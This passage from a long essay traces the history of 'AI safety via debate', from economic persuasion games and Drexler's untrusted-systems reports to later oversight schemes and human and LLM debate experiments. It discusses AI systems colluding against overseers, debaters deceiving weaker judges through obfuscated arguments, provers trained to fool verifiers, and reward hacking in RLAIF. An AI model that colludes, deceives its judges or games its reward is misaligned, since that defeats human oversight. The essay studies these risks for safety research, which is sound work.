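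The reports are equally informative, yet neither Monday's nor Wednesday's answers the other. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule contains at least one such pair. The listener learns both from the report a debater chose and from those he passed over. People seem to make similar inferences without any theory. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether to answer Tuesday's report with Wednesday's or Thursday's, about 69% chose Wednesday's, perhaps because skipping Wednesday looks like admitting that its report wouldn't help.

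In another example, debate does worse than a single speaker. The debaters argue about education in five capital cities, two of them in the Far East. Real listeners need rules they can state simply, so Glazer and Rubinstein considered rules that only distinguish Far Eastern cities from the others. When the debaters take turns, the best such rule gives seven wrong verdicts, compared with four when a single speaker must name two cities from the same group. So an opponent can make the outcome worse if the judge can't apply a subtle enough rule, though this depends heavily on the limit of two arguments.

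### A game that always finds the truth

Glazer and Rubinstein came much closer to AI safety via debate in a brief comment about a rule they had excluded. Under that rule, the first debater lists three days on which he says his channel is better. The second wins if and only if he can show that the other channel is better on one of those days.

This rule never gives a wrong verdict. If the first debater is right, he can list three days that really favour him, and his opponent can't disprove any of them. If he is wrong, at most two days favour him, so any list of three includes a false claim, which his opponent can disprove with one report. The listener reads at most one report instead of three. With 1,001 reports, the first debater would list 501 and the listener would still read at most one.

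The first debater can lie here, because he doesn't have to prove what is on his list, but he loses if he lies. This is a small version of debate's central claim, with opposed experts, a judge who knows much less than they do, and a proof that the honest side wins. Glazer and Rubinstein published it 17 years before Irving and colleagues proposed debate, and gave it one paragraph. They set it aside because they wanted to study how counterarguments relate to arguments, and here the first debater offers only a list.

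In a 1995 model by Lipman and Seppi, debaters can make claims without proof and bring evidence against each other's claims. "Little provability" was enough for an equilibrium in which the listener believes a party's claim unless someone refutes it. This idea was therefore already part of economic theory before AI safety via debate was proposed.

The economists still had an easier problem, because a report either favours a channel or doesn't, and anyone can read it. As Vaccari (2023) points out in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, a decision maker can rely on well-informed opponents if misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but people can often misreport at a reasonable cost. An AI system that writes sentences can produce a false statement as easily as a true one.

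Suppose the question is whether raising the minimum wage reduces poverty. The first debater lists three studies that support her, and her opponent says one of them is badly flawed. In the television example, the listener would learn who was right by reading the report. Here the listener may be unable to judge the study, so the debaters have to keep narrowing the dispute, as in Christiano's bets and the refereed games of complexity theory. The economic models stop after a move or two, so an economist who started from Glazer and Rubinstein would have had to add the further moves.

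Adding the training would probably have been easier. Glazer and Rubinstein treat each set of facts as a zero-sum game and assume the players play it perfectly. By the end of 2017, a machine-learning researcher who saw such a game would naturally have thought of training the players through self-play. The economists didn't need to do this because they were explaining how people argue.

### Drexler's untrusted systems

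Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, recommended "fact forums" in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). In these forums, human experts on opposite sides of a technical dispute would argue under agreed procedures to try to settle questions of fact for the public.

His later work on AI starts from the assumption that nobody can trust the systems. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, imagines that AI systems can already improve themselves, that their workings are opaque, and that people will use them anyway. MDL stands for "minimum description length", a measure of how compact a system is. His main proposal is to make powerful systems ignorant:

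1. An AI system produces the smallest system it can that is still able to learn. Such a system has little room for facts about the world or plans to change it.
2. People teach copies of this learner one narrow subject each, and control what information they receive.
3. Each copy starts every task from the same saved state, so it remembers nothing from earlier tasks.
4. People combine the specialists to do broader work. In engineering, for example, some would generate designs and others would test and score them.

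The last step has one group propose designs and another check them, but the groups aren't opponents, and physical simulations decide which designs are good. Drexler's proposal makes systems safer by limiting what they know, while debate relies on conflict between agents that know a great deal.

Near the end, however, Drexler lists some open questions, including whether we could structure "multilateral games among untrusted superintelligent systems" to get trustworthy solutions to the problem of dangerous AI agents. He wrote this in April 2015, three years before the debate proposal. Irving and colleagues were also looking for a game between untrusted systems that would produce a trustworthy result. But Drexler doesn't describe the game, its judge or its rewards, or explain why the result would be trustworthy.

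It isn't clear whether Drexler arrived at the question independently of Christiano. Drexler thanks Christiano, among others, for conversations that benefited the report, and Christiano had written in 2014 about experts arguing in front of Judy. Either may have influenced the other, or there may have been no influence.

Drexler's interest was older than those conversations. He recalls describing strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and then the chair of his doctoral committee, around 1990. Minsky suggested that he write them up, and "procrastination ensued" for about 25 years. The 2015 report grew out of that thinking, though Drexler doesn't say whether the early strategies set AI systems against each other. This gap matters for estimating the delay, because somebody else can have an idea long before they publish it.

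### The collusion objection

Drexler returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), another report for the same institute. One section discusses collusion among oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions, and he later adapted it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent system, and argues that people can readily avoid collusion.

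Suppose ten oracles could all benefit by hiding the same flaw in a plan, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it anyway. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50 oracles it is about 0.5%. If the designers also reward any oracle that exposes the flaw, silence becomes even less likely. These figures assume that the oracles decide independently. Fifty copies of one system might all make the same decision, in which case using more copies would not help.

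This section of Drexler's report answers a question that debate also has to answer, but the report came out in January 2019, eight months after the debate paper. It is also doubtful that the report was independent of debate, because the Future of Humanity Institute had organised the retreat where debate's authors discussed their work in January 2018. Drexler could easily have heard about debate there or from colleagues. His 2015 question is better evidence because it came before the debate paper.

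The objection that AI systems would collude may have mattered more than any of the proposals. In a LessWrong post written after debate was proposed, Drexler reports that many AI safety researchers, when asked about using several systems, argue that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. Someone who believed this would have had no reason to develop a scheme with two AI debaters. Writers on oracles also worried that even a system confined to answering questions could manipulate its readers, and two such systems competing to persuade a person could seem twice as dangerous.

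Debate's zero-sum rule answered both objections, because it also gives each agent a reason to expose the other's manipulation. That answer may be wrong for real systems, but it turned a familiar suggestion into a proposal. People who thought of the idea but dropped it because of the objections would have written little about it, so more people may have had the idea than the record shows.

The largest gap in this record is posts on LessWrong and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where researchers discussed AI alignment theory. Christiano's Arbital essay about ten arguing programs is the closest known example, but someone else may have posted a similar idea on those forums. Without a systematic search of their archives, the lack of a known post is not evidence that nobody wrote one. A short comment proposing that two AIs argue would be unsurprising, but one that also explained why the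 honest AI should win would considerably change the estimate of the delay.

IBM began Project Debater in 2012 and showed the system debating people in public in June 2018, a month after OpenAI announced debate. IBM built it to argue well against a human opponent in front of an audience. The company was demonstrating what a machine could do with language, and had no need to show that the better-supported side would win. Project Debater therefore was not an independent version of OpenAI's idea, despite the resemblance, but it shows that a large company could decide to build a debating machine without thinking of it as a way to supervise AI.

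### A commonplace and a missing mechanism

The four-part test separates the economists' work from the proposals about AI.

| Work | AI agents on opposing sides | Weaker judge | Verdict trains or supervises them | Argument for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | People | Yes | No | Yes, if nobody can fake evidence |
| Shin | People | Less informed about the case | No | Yes, with the burden of proof in the right place |
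| Dewatripont and Tirole | People | Yes | It pays them, with no training | Yes, opposed rewards bring out evidence on both sides |
| Glazer and Rubinstein | People | Yes | No | Yes, if the judge can check one fact |
| Drexler (2015) | Only as an open question | Implied | Not described | Not described |
| Project Debater | One AI system against a person | An audience | No | No |

The economics papers usually lack the training signal, and they involve people instead of AI agents. Drexler's question and Project Debater also lack the argument for honesty. None of this earlier work passes the test, though most of the parts missing from one literature are present in the other.

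Some of these ideas are too general to count as near misses. Many courts have opponents argue before a judge, and anyone worried about an untrustworthy expert might think of asking a second one. Both ideas were common long before 2018, but they have little bearing on how long debate would have been delayed, because an AI researcher couldn't learn from them what to build or why it might be safe.

Glazer and Rubinstein's excluded rule came close to debate in its logic, since it has a proof that lying loses and needs very little from the judge, while Drexler's question came close in its purpose. To get from either one to debate, somebody had to know that AI oversight was a problem, believe that opposition could overcome collusion and persuasion, and extend the argument to claims that no single fact can settle. An AI safety researcher with some training in game theory could have done this without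 Christiano's work on amplification. Economics was therefore a plausible second route to debate, besides complexity theory, and it offered a simpler reason to expect honesty to win.

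## Similar schemes published after May 2018

If debate was about to be discovered in 2018, people working on other problems should have later found something like it, even though the paper was already published. About a dozen later schemes resemble debate. Most came from people who had read the paper or knew its authors, so their dates don't help much in estimating how much later debate would have been proposed without them. A few grew out of research on explaining neural networks or on interactive proofs, and one of those appeared only 17 months after debate.

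### Recursive reward modeling and critiques

Six months after debate, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out a plan for the same problem, mostly from DeepMind. It builds on reward modeling, in which a person rates an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains on the predictions. This stops working when the person can't tell good work from bad. Recursive reward modeling brings in other agents to help:

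1. People train an agent on a task whose results they can judge unaided.
2. That agent helps them judge a second agent, which is learning a harder task.
3. The second agent helps them judge a third, and so on.

Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take people far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers in the ordinary way.

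The basic scheme doesn't reward the helpers when the novel fails, so they aren't the author's opponents. But Leike and colleagues nearly proposed debate in two remarks. They suggested that the agents could be copies of one agent playing an adversarial game, and that one agent could propose how to split up an evaluation while another pointed out what the split had missed.

The argument for trusting the final agent is inductive, with each trustworthy agent helping people train a trustworthy successor. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would build up. If each agent kept 95% of the reliability of the one before, about 60% of the original reliability would remain after ten steps.

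This proposal was not independent of debate. Leike had commented on early versions of debate, and the paper calls its method an instance of amplification, credits its complexity analogy to the debate paper and thanks all three of debate's authors. Still, the DeepMind team had its own reasons to want such a scheme. Leike and Shane Legg had helped write the 2017 paper on human preferences, and anyone who relies on human ratings will eventually need a way to rate work that people can't follow. Without debate, this team would have been among the most likely to reach something similar, probably by asking how to check the AI systems that help human raters. We can't tell how long that would have taken, because Leike knew about debate before the public did.

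OpenAI's later work on critiques is similar to debate. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger model to find bugs in code. Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, was an author of both papers. The critic in this work has no opponent to answer it, which OpenAI had described in 2018 as the step just before debate.

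### Market making and a fork of debate

In May 2020, Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* named amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as the three major contenders among the available schemes. Christiano had invented amplification, co-written the debate paper and inspired recursive reward modeling. This suggests that few people outside his circle were designing oversight schemes.

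Hubinger soon proposed his own scheme in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a person will think about a question when the procedure ends. A second model then shows the person whatever will move them furthest from that prediction. The first model predicts again, and the models repeat this until the prediction stops changing.

Suppose the first model predicts that a traveller will end up 70% confident that Bali is the best destination. The second model then mentions the late passport, and the traveller's confidence falls to 20%. After enough training, the first model should predict such arguments before the second produces them. Its prediction should then match what the traveller would believe after hearing every argument that could change their mind, so users can rely on it without hearing them.

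Market making passes the four-part test. The models have opposed aims, the person may know much less than either, both models train on the person's changes of mind, and there is some reason to believe a prediction that no argument can shift. Each model also needs to look only one step ahead, which might discourage long-term plotting. Like debate, market making could still settle on a false answer if the person were open to misleading arguments. The post describes the scheme as based on debate and thanks Christiano, so it can't count as an independent discovery.

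Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes an agenda shared by New York University and the AI company Anthropic. The agenda also passes the test and descends from the 2018 paper. Two language models argue for opposite answers to a two-choice question. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the model arguing for A gets a small reward and its opponent gets a small penalty. The judge can ask questions throughout, and should stay at 50% confidence until one side has given a fully satisfactory argument, even if the other side has argued badly.

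This last rule departs from the original more than it seems to. The 2018 scheme was meant for questions whose complete argument is too long for anyone to read, whereas Bowman's judge has to be able to follow all of it. He acknowledged that this makes the opponent partly redundant, because a careful judge could insist on a complete argument from a single model. He kept the opponent mainly because he didn't want to depend on human judges never making mistakes.

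Somebody who had never heard of PSPACE could have designed Bowman's version. It needs only language models good enough to argue and the idea that an expert will find it harder to mislead people when a rival can respond. In December 2023 Bowman still thought models were too weak to debate GPQA, a set of postgraduate science questions on which GPT-4 with web search scored 39%. Later models have done far better on it, so that obstacle has gone. Without the 2018 paper, a language researcher might therefore have proposed a similar version in the 2020s, when the experiment became practical, although the people who did propose one had read the paper.

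### Rival generators in 2019

Researchers trying to explain neural networks had a cheating problem unrelated to superhuman AI. In a common method, one network picks a few words from a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. If it classifies well, the chosen words should explain the decision. But the two networks can learn a code, such as a comma for "positive" and a full stop for "negative", that makes the classification perfect without explaining it.

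Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, prevented this by adding a second, competing generator. For the label "negative", one generator picks words from negative reviews and the other from positive reviews. Both are trained to make a third network, the discriminator, classify their words as coming from a negative review.

Suppose commas appear in 95% of all reviews, and the word "watery" appears in 10% of negative reviews but only 1% of positive ones. If the honest generator picks commas, its rival can do the same, and the discriminator can only guess. If it picks "watery" whenever it can, the rival can match it only a tenth as often. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a discriminator that sees "watery" should assign a 91% probability to the review being negative. So the honest generator does best by picking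 words that distinguish the labels. Chang and colleagues proved a general version of this for texts whose words occur independently, an assumption that real texts only roughly satisfy.

The game closely resembles the digit experiment in the debate paper. In both, players reveal true fragments of an input to a judge that sees nothing else, and the judge's verdict decides who did well. In this game the verdict is also used to train the players, which was not done in the digit experiment. The fragments were about 20% of the words in Amazon product reviews and 10% in beer and hotel reviews.

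It is less like debate in other ways. For any one review, the generators arguing for "positive" and "negative" send their output to different discriminators, so no discriminator receives both sides. The discriminators also learn from reviews whose labels are already known, whereas oversight is for questions that nobody can answer with confidence.

Most importantly, Chang and colleagues counted it as a success in their trials with people when words chosen for the wrong label fooled the reader. They weren't trying to make the honest side win, and for an overseer this outcome would be an alarming failure. One beer review praised the drink's appearance, including its "frothy light brown head", but the generator for the opposite label picked out "really light body like water", a remark about how the beer felt in the mouth. On hotel cleanliness, such selections led readers to the wrong sentiment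 69% of the time, often by using comments about something else.

The paper does not cite the debate paper among its 32 references. It traces the game to generative adversarial networks and to the habit of listing pros and cons. Those sources are enough to explain the design, because a generative adversarial network already trains one network to fool another, and earlier work had described the cheating.

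But researchers in the neighbouring field did know about debate by then. Three months later, *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020) applied it to databases of facts. For the claim that Michael Jordan is a professional basketball player, one agent looks for chains of related facts that support it and another looks for chains against it. A judge network uses the chains to decide whether the claim is true and scores each agent's arguments. The agents learn from these scores. When people judged instead of the network, their majority vote was right on nine out of ten statements.

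Hildebrandt and colleagues, at Siemens and a Munich university, wanted to make predictions explainable and say that the 2018 paper inspired them. So researchers well outside AI safety knew of the paper within 20 months. This makes it somewhat more plausible that Chang and colleagues had heard of it too, although it had no obvious influence on their game.

### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) adopted the 2019 game and gave it the purpose it lacked. They credit its basic setup to Chang and colleagues, and its guarantees to the Merlin-Arthur protocol, a kind of interactive proof. Arthur, a classifier, sees only one fragment of an image, chosen either by Merlin to lead him to the right answer or by Morgana to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who sent the fragment, and may answer "Don't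 know!"

Suppose each image shows a boat or an island, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could cheat by sending a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island. Arthur would classify every image correctly, even though neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. Morgana can exploit this by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, because Arthur would then answer "island". Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show him the boat or island itself.

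Wäldchen and colleagues turned this into a guarantee about how informative Merlin's fragments are. Let ε_c be the share of images on which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and ε_s the share on which the best possible Morgana gets a wrong one. If the two classes are equally common, the chance that an image containing one of Merlin's fragments belongs to the class he used it for is at least

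1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s).

The number κ measures how far features can be spread over many pictures in one class but concentrated in a few in the other. In an example where κ is 6, one class has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of six fruits, and the other has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of all six fish. If Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever he can, Arthur will be right on 12 of the 14 pictures. But each particular fish appears once in each class, so it is no evidence for either. With ε_c at 5% and ε_s at 1%, the guarantee would be about 89% for a κ of 6 and about 61% for a κ of 50.

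This scheme is closer to debate than any other that originated elsewhere. Merlin and Morgana are opposed, Arthur sees less than they do, the agents learn from his answers, and a theorem connects Morgana's failures to the quality of Merlin's evidence. On a generous reading, it has all four parts of debate. But the designers have to know the right answer to give Merlin the honest role, so the scheme doesn't explain why an agent rewarded only for winning would tell the truth. Merlin and Morgana also don't exchange arguments.

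Wäldchen and colleagues discuss debate as an alternative and give a counterexample to show that it can't offer the same guarantee. Each item is a pair of numbers, such as (3, 4) in one class and (3, 2) in the other, arranged so that no single number reveals the class. Merlin always sends the smaller number, and Arthur assumes the pair has the largest possible total. Given a 3, he correctly picks (3, 4) over (3, 2). In a debate, Arthur sees both players' messages, so Morgana can only repeat the 3 or complete the pair with the 4, neither of which changes his answer.

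Arthur is right every time in this example, so the example shows only that debate can fail to explain an answer. This failure matters less to an overseer who wants the correct answer than to a researcher who wants to know which parts of the input determined it.

### Schemes with a single prover

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, started from interactive proofs and needed only one untrusted agent. The verifier gets a reward for correct answers, while the more powerful prover gets one whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. Their interests agree when the true answer is "yes" but conflict when it is "no", so the verifier has to learn which of the prover's messages it can check.

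One experiment used images of 10 by 10 squares containing a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to name the colour but could look at only part of the image, and the prover suggested where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and trained the prover further to deceive it. The verifier still recognised every true "yes", and 99% to 100% of its "yes" answers were right. Another verifier, which had trained with a purely helpful prover, faced the same attack, and none of its "yes" answers were right, because it had learned to rely on a code from the prover instead of checking the image.

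The order of play strongly affects whether the game leads to sound proof checking. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the question. A sound way of checking proofs is a stable outcome in only three of them. If the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. If the verifier commits first and sees the question later, the stable outcomes are exactly the sound ones. This is a good argument for honesty, though it assumes that a sound way of checking exists.

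Hammond and Adam-Day went beyond these tiny tasks in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which generalised the framework, proposed new protocols and used language models to check computer code. Their scheme builds directly on the 2021 one, so it isn't another independent case.

Self-proving models, which Noga Amit and colleagues introduced in 2024, also have a single prover. The model learns to give an answer, such as the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a proof that convinces a fixed checking program. Amit's coauthors included Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented interactive proofs, and Guy Rothblum, who had helped design refereed delegation, in which rival servers expose each other's errors. Rothblum knew how to use an opposing prover but did not use one here, which is further reason to doubt that complexity theorists would have produced debate on their own.

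### Language models that discuss

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (May 2023) gave the word "debate" a second meaning in AI research. In its method, several copies of a language model answer the same question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The method beat single-model baselines on six kinds of task. Those comparisons are now out of date because developers have since trained single models to reason at length before answering.

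The scheme resembles the 2018 proposal mostly in name. The copies try to agree on an answer, and none of them gains when another loses. Much of the benefit probably comes from averaging out mistakes. If three copies are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 78% of the time, even if nothing rewards honesty. But if all the copies share a misconception, nothing rewards any of them for exposing it.

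Tian Liang and colleagues came somewhat closer the same month. Their models have to disagree with each other, and another model judges the debate and decides the final answer. But the judge is much the same kind of model as the debaters, and its decisions don't train them. Liang and colleagues wanted to stop a model from sticking to its first answer. Whether either group knew of the 2018 paper hardly matters, since both were solving a different problem and didn't need its argument for honesty.

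### Proposals since 2025

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes that AI models trade on claims. An automated market maker posts a price for each claim, and the models buy or sell according to what they believe. If a claim that pays $1 when true costs 60 cents, a model that is 80% sure of it will buy it, which raises the price. After enough trades, the price should reflect the models' collective confidence in the claim.

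The paper credits this to a 2020 work by someone named Holmes. This is quite possibly a mistake, because the name "market making", the year and the emphasis on models that look only one step ahead all match Hubinger's post. The paper also presents the market as a remedy for long-term scheming that could undermine debate. Its scheme is more likely to have come indirectly from the 2018 proposal than to be a new discovery.

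Canetti's refereed learning, also from 2025, comes more clearly from a separate source, the theory of refereed games, but it doesn't train its provers.

| Scheme | Date | Stated origin | Parts of the test met | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling | November 2018 | Reward modeling and amplification | Weaker judge, training, a partial argument | None |
| Rival generators (Chang and colleagues) | October 2019 | Generative adversarial networks, pros and cons | Judge that sees less, training, opponents in separate games | Probable |
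| Knowledge-graph debate (Hildebrandt and colleagues) | January 2020 | The 2018 paper | Opponents, judge that sees less, training | None |
| Market making | 2020 | Debate | All four | None |
| Prover-verifier games (Anil and colleagues) | August 2021 | Interactive proofs | Weaker judge, training, argument for honesty | Partial |
| Merlin-Arthur classifiers (Wäldchen and colleagues) | June 2022 | Interactive proofs and the 2019 game | All four on a generous reading | Plausible |
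| Model-written critiques | 2022 and 2024 | OpenAI's oversight research | Human judge, training | None |
| Multi-agent debate | May 2023 | Improving a model's answers | Opponents in one version | A different idea |
| Bowman's agenda | 2023 | The 2018 paper | All four | None |
| Self-proving models | May 2024 | Interactive proofs | Weaker judge, training, proof | Plausible, but no opponent |
| Neural interactive proofs | December 2024 | Prover-verifier games | Depends on the protocol | Second-hand |
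| Refereed learning | 2025 | Refereed games | Opponents, weaker judge, proof | Plausible |
| Models trading on claims | November 2025 | A 2020 work on market making | Weaker overseer, incentives, no direct opponents | Doubtful |

### Reading the citations

The last column relies heavily on whom each paper cites, which can mislead in both directions. A citation doesn't prove that an idea came from the work cited. Researchers often find related work after finishing their own, or cite it because a reviewer asked them to. Wäldchen and colleagues released their first version in June 2022 and published at a conference in 2024. The conference version discusses debate in an appendix on alternatives, and that discussion could easily have been added late.

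Anil and colleagues also cite the 2018 paper, mainly to explain how their approach differs. They contrast their own aim, discovering ways to check a proof, with the 2018 paper's reliance on opponents, and say it is closer in spirit to an "adversarial debate game from the rationalist community", citing Barnes and Christiano. But that game continued the 2018 project, with one of the same authors. People who had built on debate would probably not have separated the two like this, which is mild evidence that Anil and colleagues did not start from debate.

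A missing citation doesn't prove independence either. People hear ideas in talks and conversations, and may later forget where they came from. The debate paper doesn't cite Christiano's essays, although he co-wrote it. A reader who relied on citations would wrongly conclude that his writing on arguments and wagers had not influenced it.

A missing citation is still stronger evidence about independence than a citation is. Suppose authors who got an idea from the 2018 paper cite it 90% of the time, and authors who had the idea themselves cite the paper 50% of the time because they found it later. If independence starts at even odds, a missing citation raises its probability to 83%, while a citation lowers it only to 36%. These rates are guesses, but a missing citation would remain the stronger evidence under most plausible alternatives.

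The stated sources of the 2019 game and Merlin-Arthur classifiers can explain everything in them. The 2019 game combines adversarial networks with a known problem in explaining classifiers, and the requirement in Merlin-Arthur classifiers that no liar should succeed came from interactive proofs. Market making contains a part that its other stated sources can't explain, and its author says that part came from debate.

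On this evidence, two routes could plausibly have led to something like debate without its authors. One led from adversarial networks to rival generators in 2019 and Merlin-Arthur classifiers in 2022. The other led from interactive proofs to prover-verifier games in 2021, neural interactive proofs and self-proving models. Merlin-Arthur classifiers draw on both routes, so the schemes are not all separate discoveries. No scheme on either route had two agents argue over a question whose answer the designers didn't know.

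## What a later proposal would have cost

If debate had first been proposed in 2022, when language models could already write passable arguments, researchers would have lacked what they actually learned from the idea in the previous four years, except for whatever they could have caught up on quickly. In those years they ran debates with people as the debaters and worked on the theory. They found several faults in the 2018 rules, including one that still has no complete solution.

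### People in place of machines

In February 2019, Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the limits of machine learning were no reason to delay research on the human side of alignment. Debate depends on a human judge with human biases, and people can play the debaters too. Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and wanted to hire full-time social scientists for it.

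*Writeup* describes debates between people that Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't. One debater was honest, and the other defended a wrong answer. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

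At first the debaters exchanged free text, and the team planned to collect many verdicts from paid online workers. It would have compared the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, right or wrong. The team dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But the debates were also unreliable with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then set a stricter target, that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

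The dishonest debaters often succeeded by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or asking new ones to distract from the weak part of their argument. The team responded with a format in which each side makes two to four short claims, the other side objects, and the next round deals with only one of the disputed objections.

This made ambiguity a bigger problem. Barnes said on AXRP that one debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one place, and the ice together with its air bubble in another. A judge who saw only one part of the argument couldn't notice the switch. The remedy was to cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater, which couldn't tell which meaning would be convenient later. People can't be copied, so the team designed games that approximate this kind of cross-examination, such as one with two people on each side.

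None of these discoveries needed a language model, because the faults were in the rules and a few patient people with a physics book could find them. Finding them took about a year and a half after the proposal was published, and a team starting in 2022 could probably have done it at least as quickly.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, described the obfuscated arguments problem, which they could not fix by changing the rules. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where the flaw is. This is a problem because debate assumes that a strong opponent can point to any flaw in an argument.

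Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found. The honest debater says the number has prime factors, and offers a proof that a standard test for primes is reliable. The dishonest debater says it has none, because no prime factor is smaller than some number X and none is larger than X. At least one of those two claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

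Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors. They found no such difference in the physics problems. There, the dishonest debater builds a misleading argument by picking a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and is probably true if the answer is right, but has only about an even chance if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim with others chosen in the same way. After many steps, either the claim under dispute happens to be true, or the argument rests on false claims that the opponent failed to identify.

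Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and only one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the false step, so the check barely distinguishes this argument from an honest one, which would always pass. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 steps, and there would be little point in holding a debate.

The problem greatly reduced what Barnes and Christiano expected from debate. The results for PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only claims in a class called MA, which most theorists believe is much smaller than either. Roughly, these are claims with a proof short enough for a debater to write out and a judge with limited time to check. Debate could still help with arguments too long for a person to follow alone, but perhaps not with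 the enormous arguments that had made it so attractive.

It also affected what they worked on. By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate, and she told AXRP that debate would need another component to extract everything a model knows. Christiano had ideas for one that would target knowledge a model has picked up from its training data but can't justify step by step. Theorists later returned to the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, for instance, addressed it, and prover-estimator debate offered a partial answer in 2025.

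The evidence for the problem is weaker than its influence suggests. Barnes said that she and Christiano had written and looked over a number of such arguments, but had not firmly established by experiment that debaters can produce them at will. The general worry was also older, as the 2018 paper had already raised the possibility that the best strategy might require more computation than any real debater has. The human debates added the observation that a liar could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language.

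### Reading comprehension, 2022–2024

The next experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long stories. If the debaters can read the story and the judge can't, they know more than the judge, much as a superhuman system would.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for the right and wrong answers, in debates of one or two turns. Judges who read the arguments did about as well as judges who didn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the debates being short and the participants lacking full access to the information.

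Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Skilled human debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't otherwise see, and the judge could ask questions. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no clear advantage.

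Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. If a judge believes every consultant, it will be right only half the time, so a protocol can look good just by making a trusting judge more sceptical. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reduced this problem by training the judge to give calibrated probabilities, so that answers it gave a 70% probability would be right about 70% of the time.

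Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without help, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. These results support the central claim of the 2018 paper, but only for cases where the judge lacks facts that the debaters can quote.

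Later in 2024, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested tasks where the judge could see everything but was a weaker reasoner. Debate still did better than consultancy, but without hidden information it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. This was a serious negative finding, because oversight often has to deal with this situation.

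The 2024 experiments needed capable language models. The two earlier experiments relied mainly on human debaters, and researchers could have run something similar in 2018 with any long story. The early proposal made these tests possible years before anyone ran them.

### Training against a weaker judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on the judgments of another model, the judge. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a remedy on difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used the known answers only to measure the results.

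In their game, Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a short critique, and a weaker model that never changes judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learns both roles. The judge votes eight times independently. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

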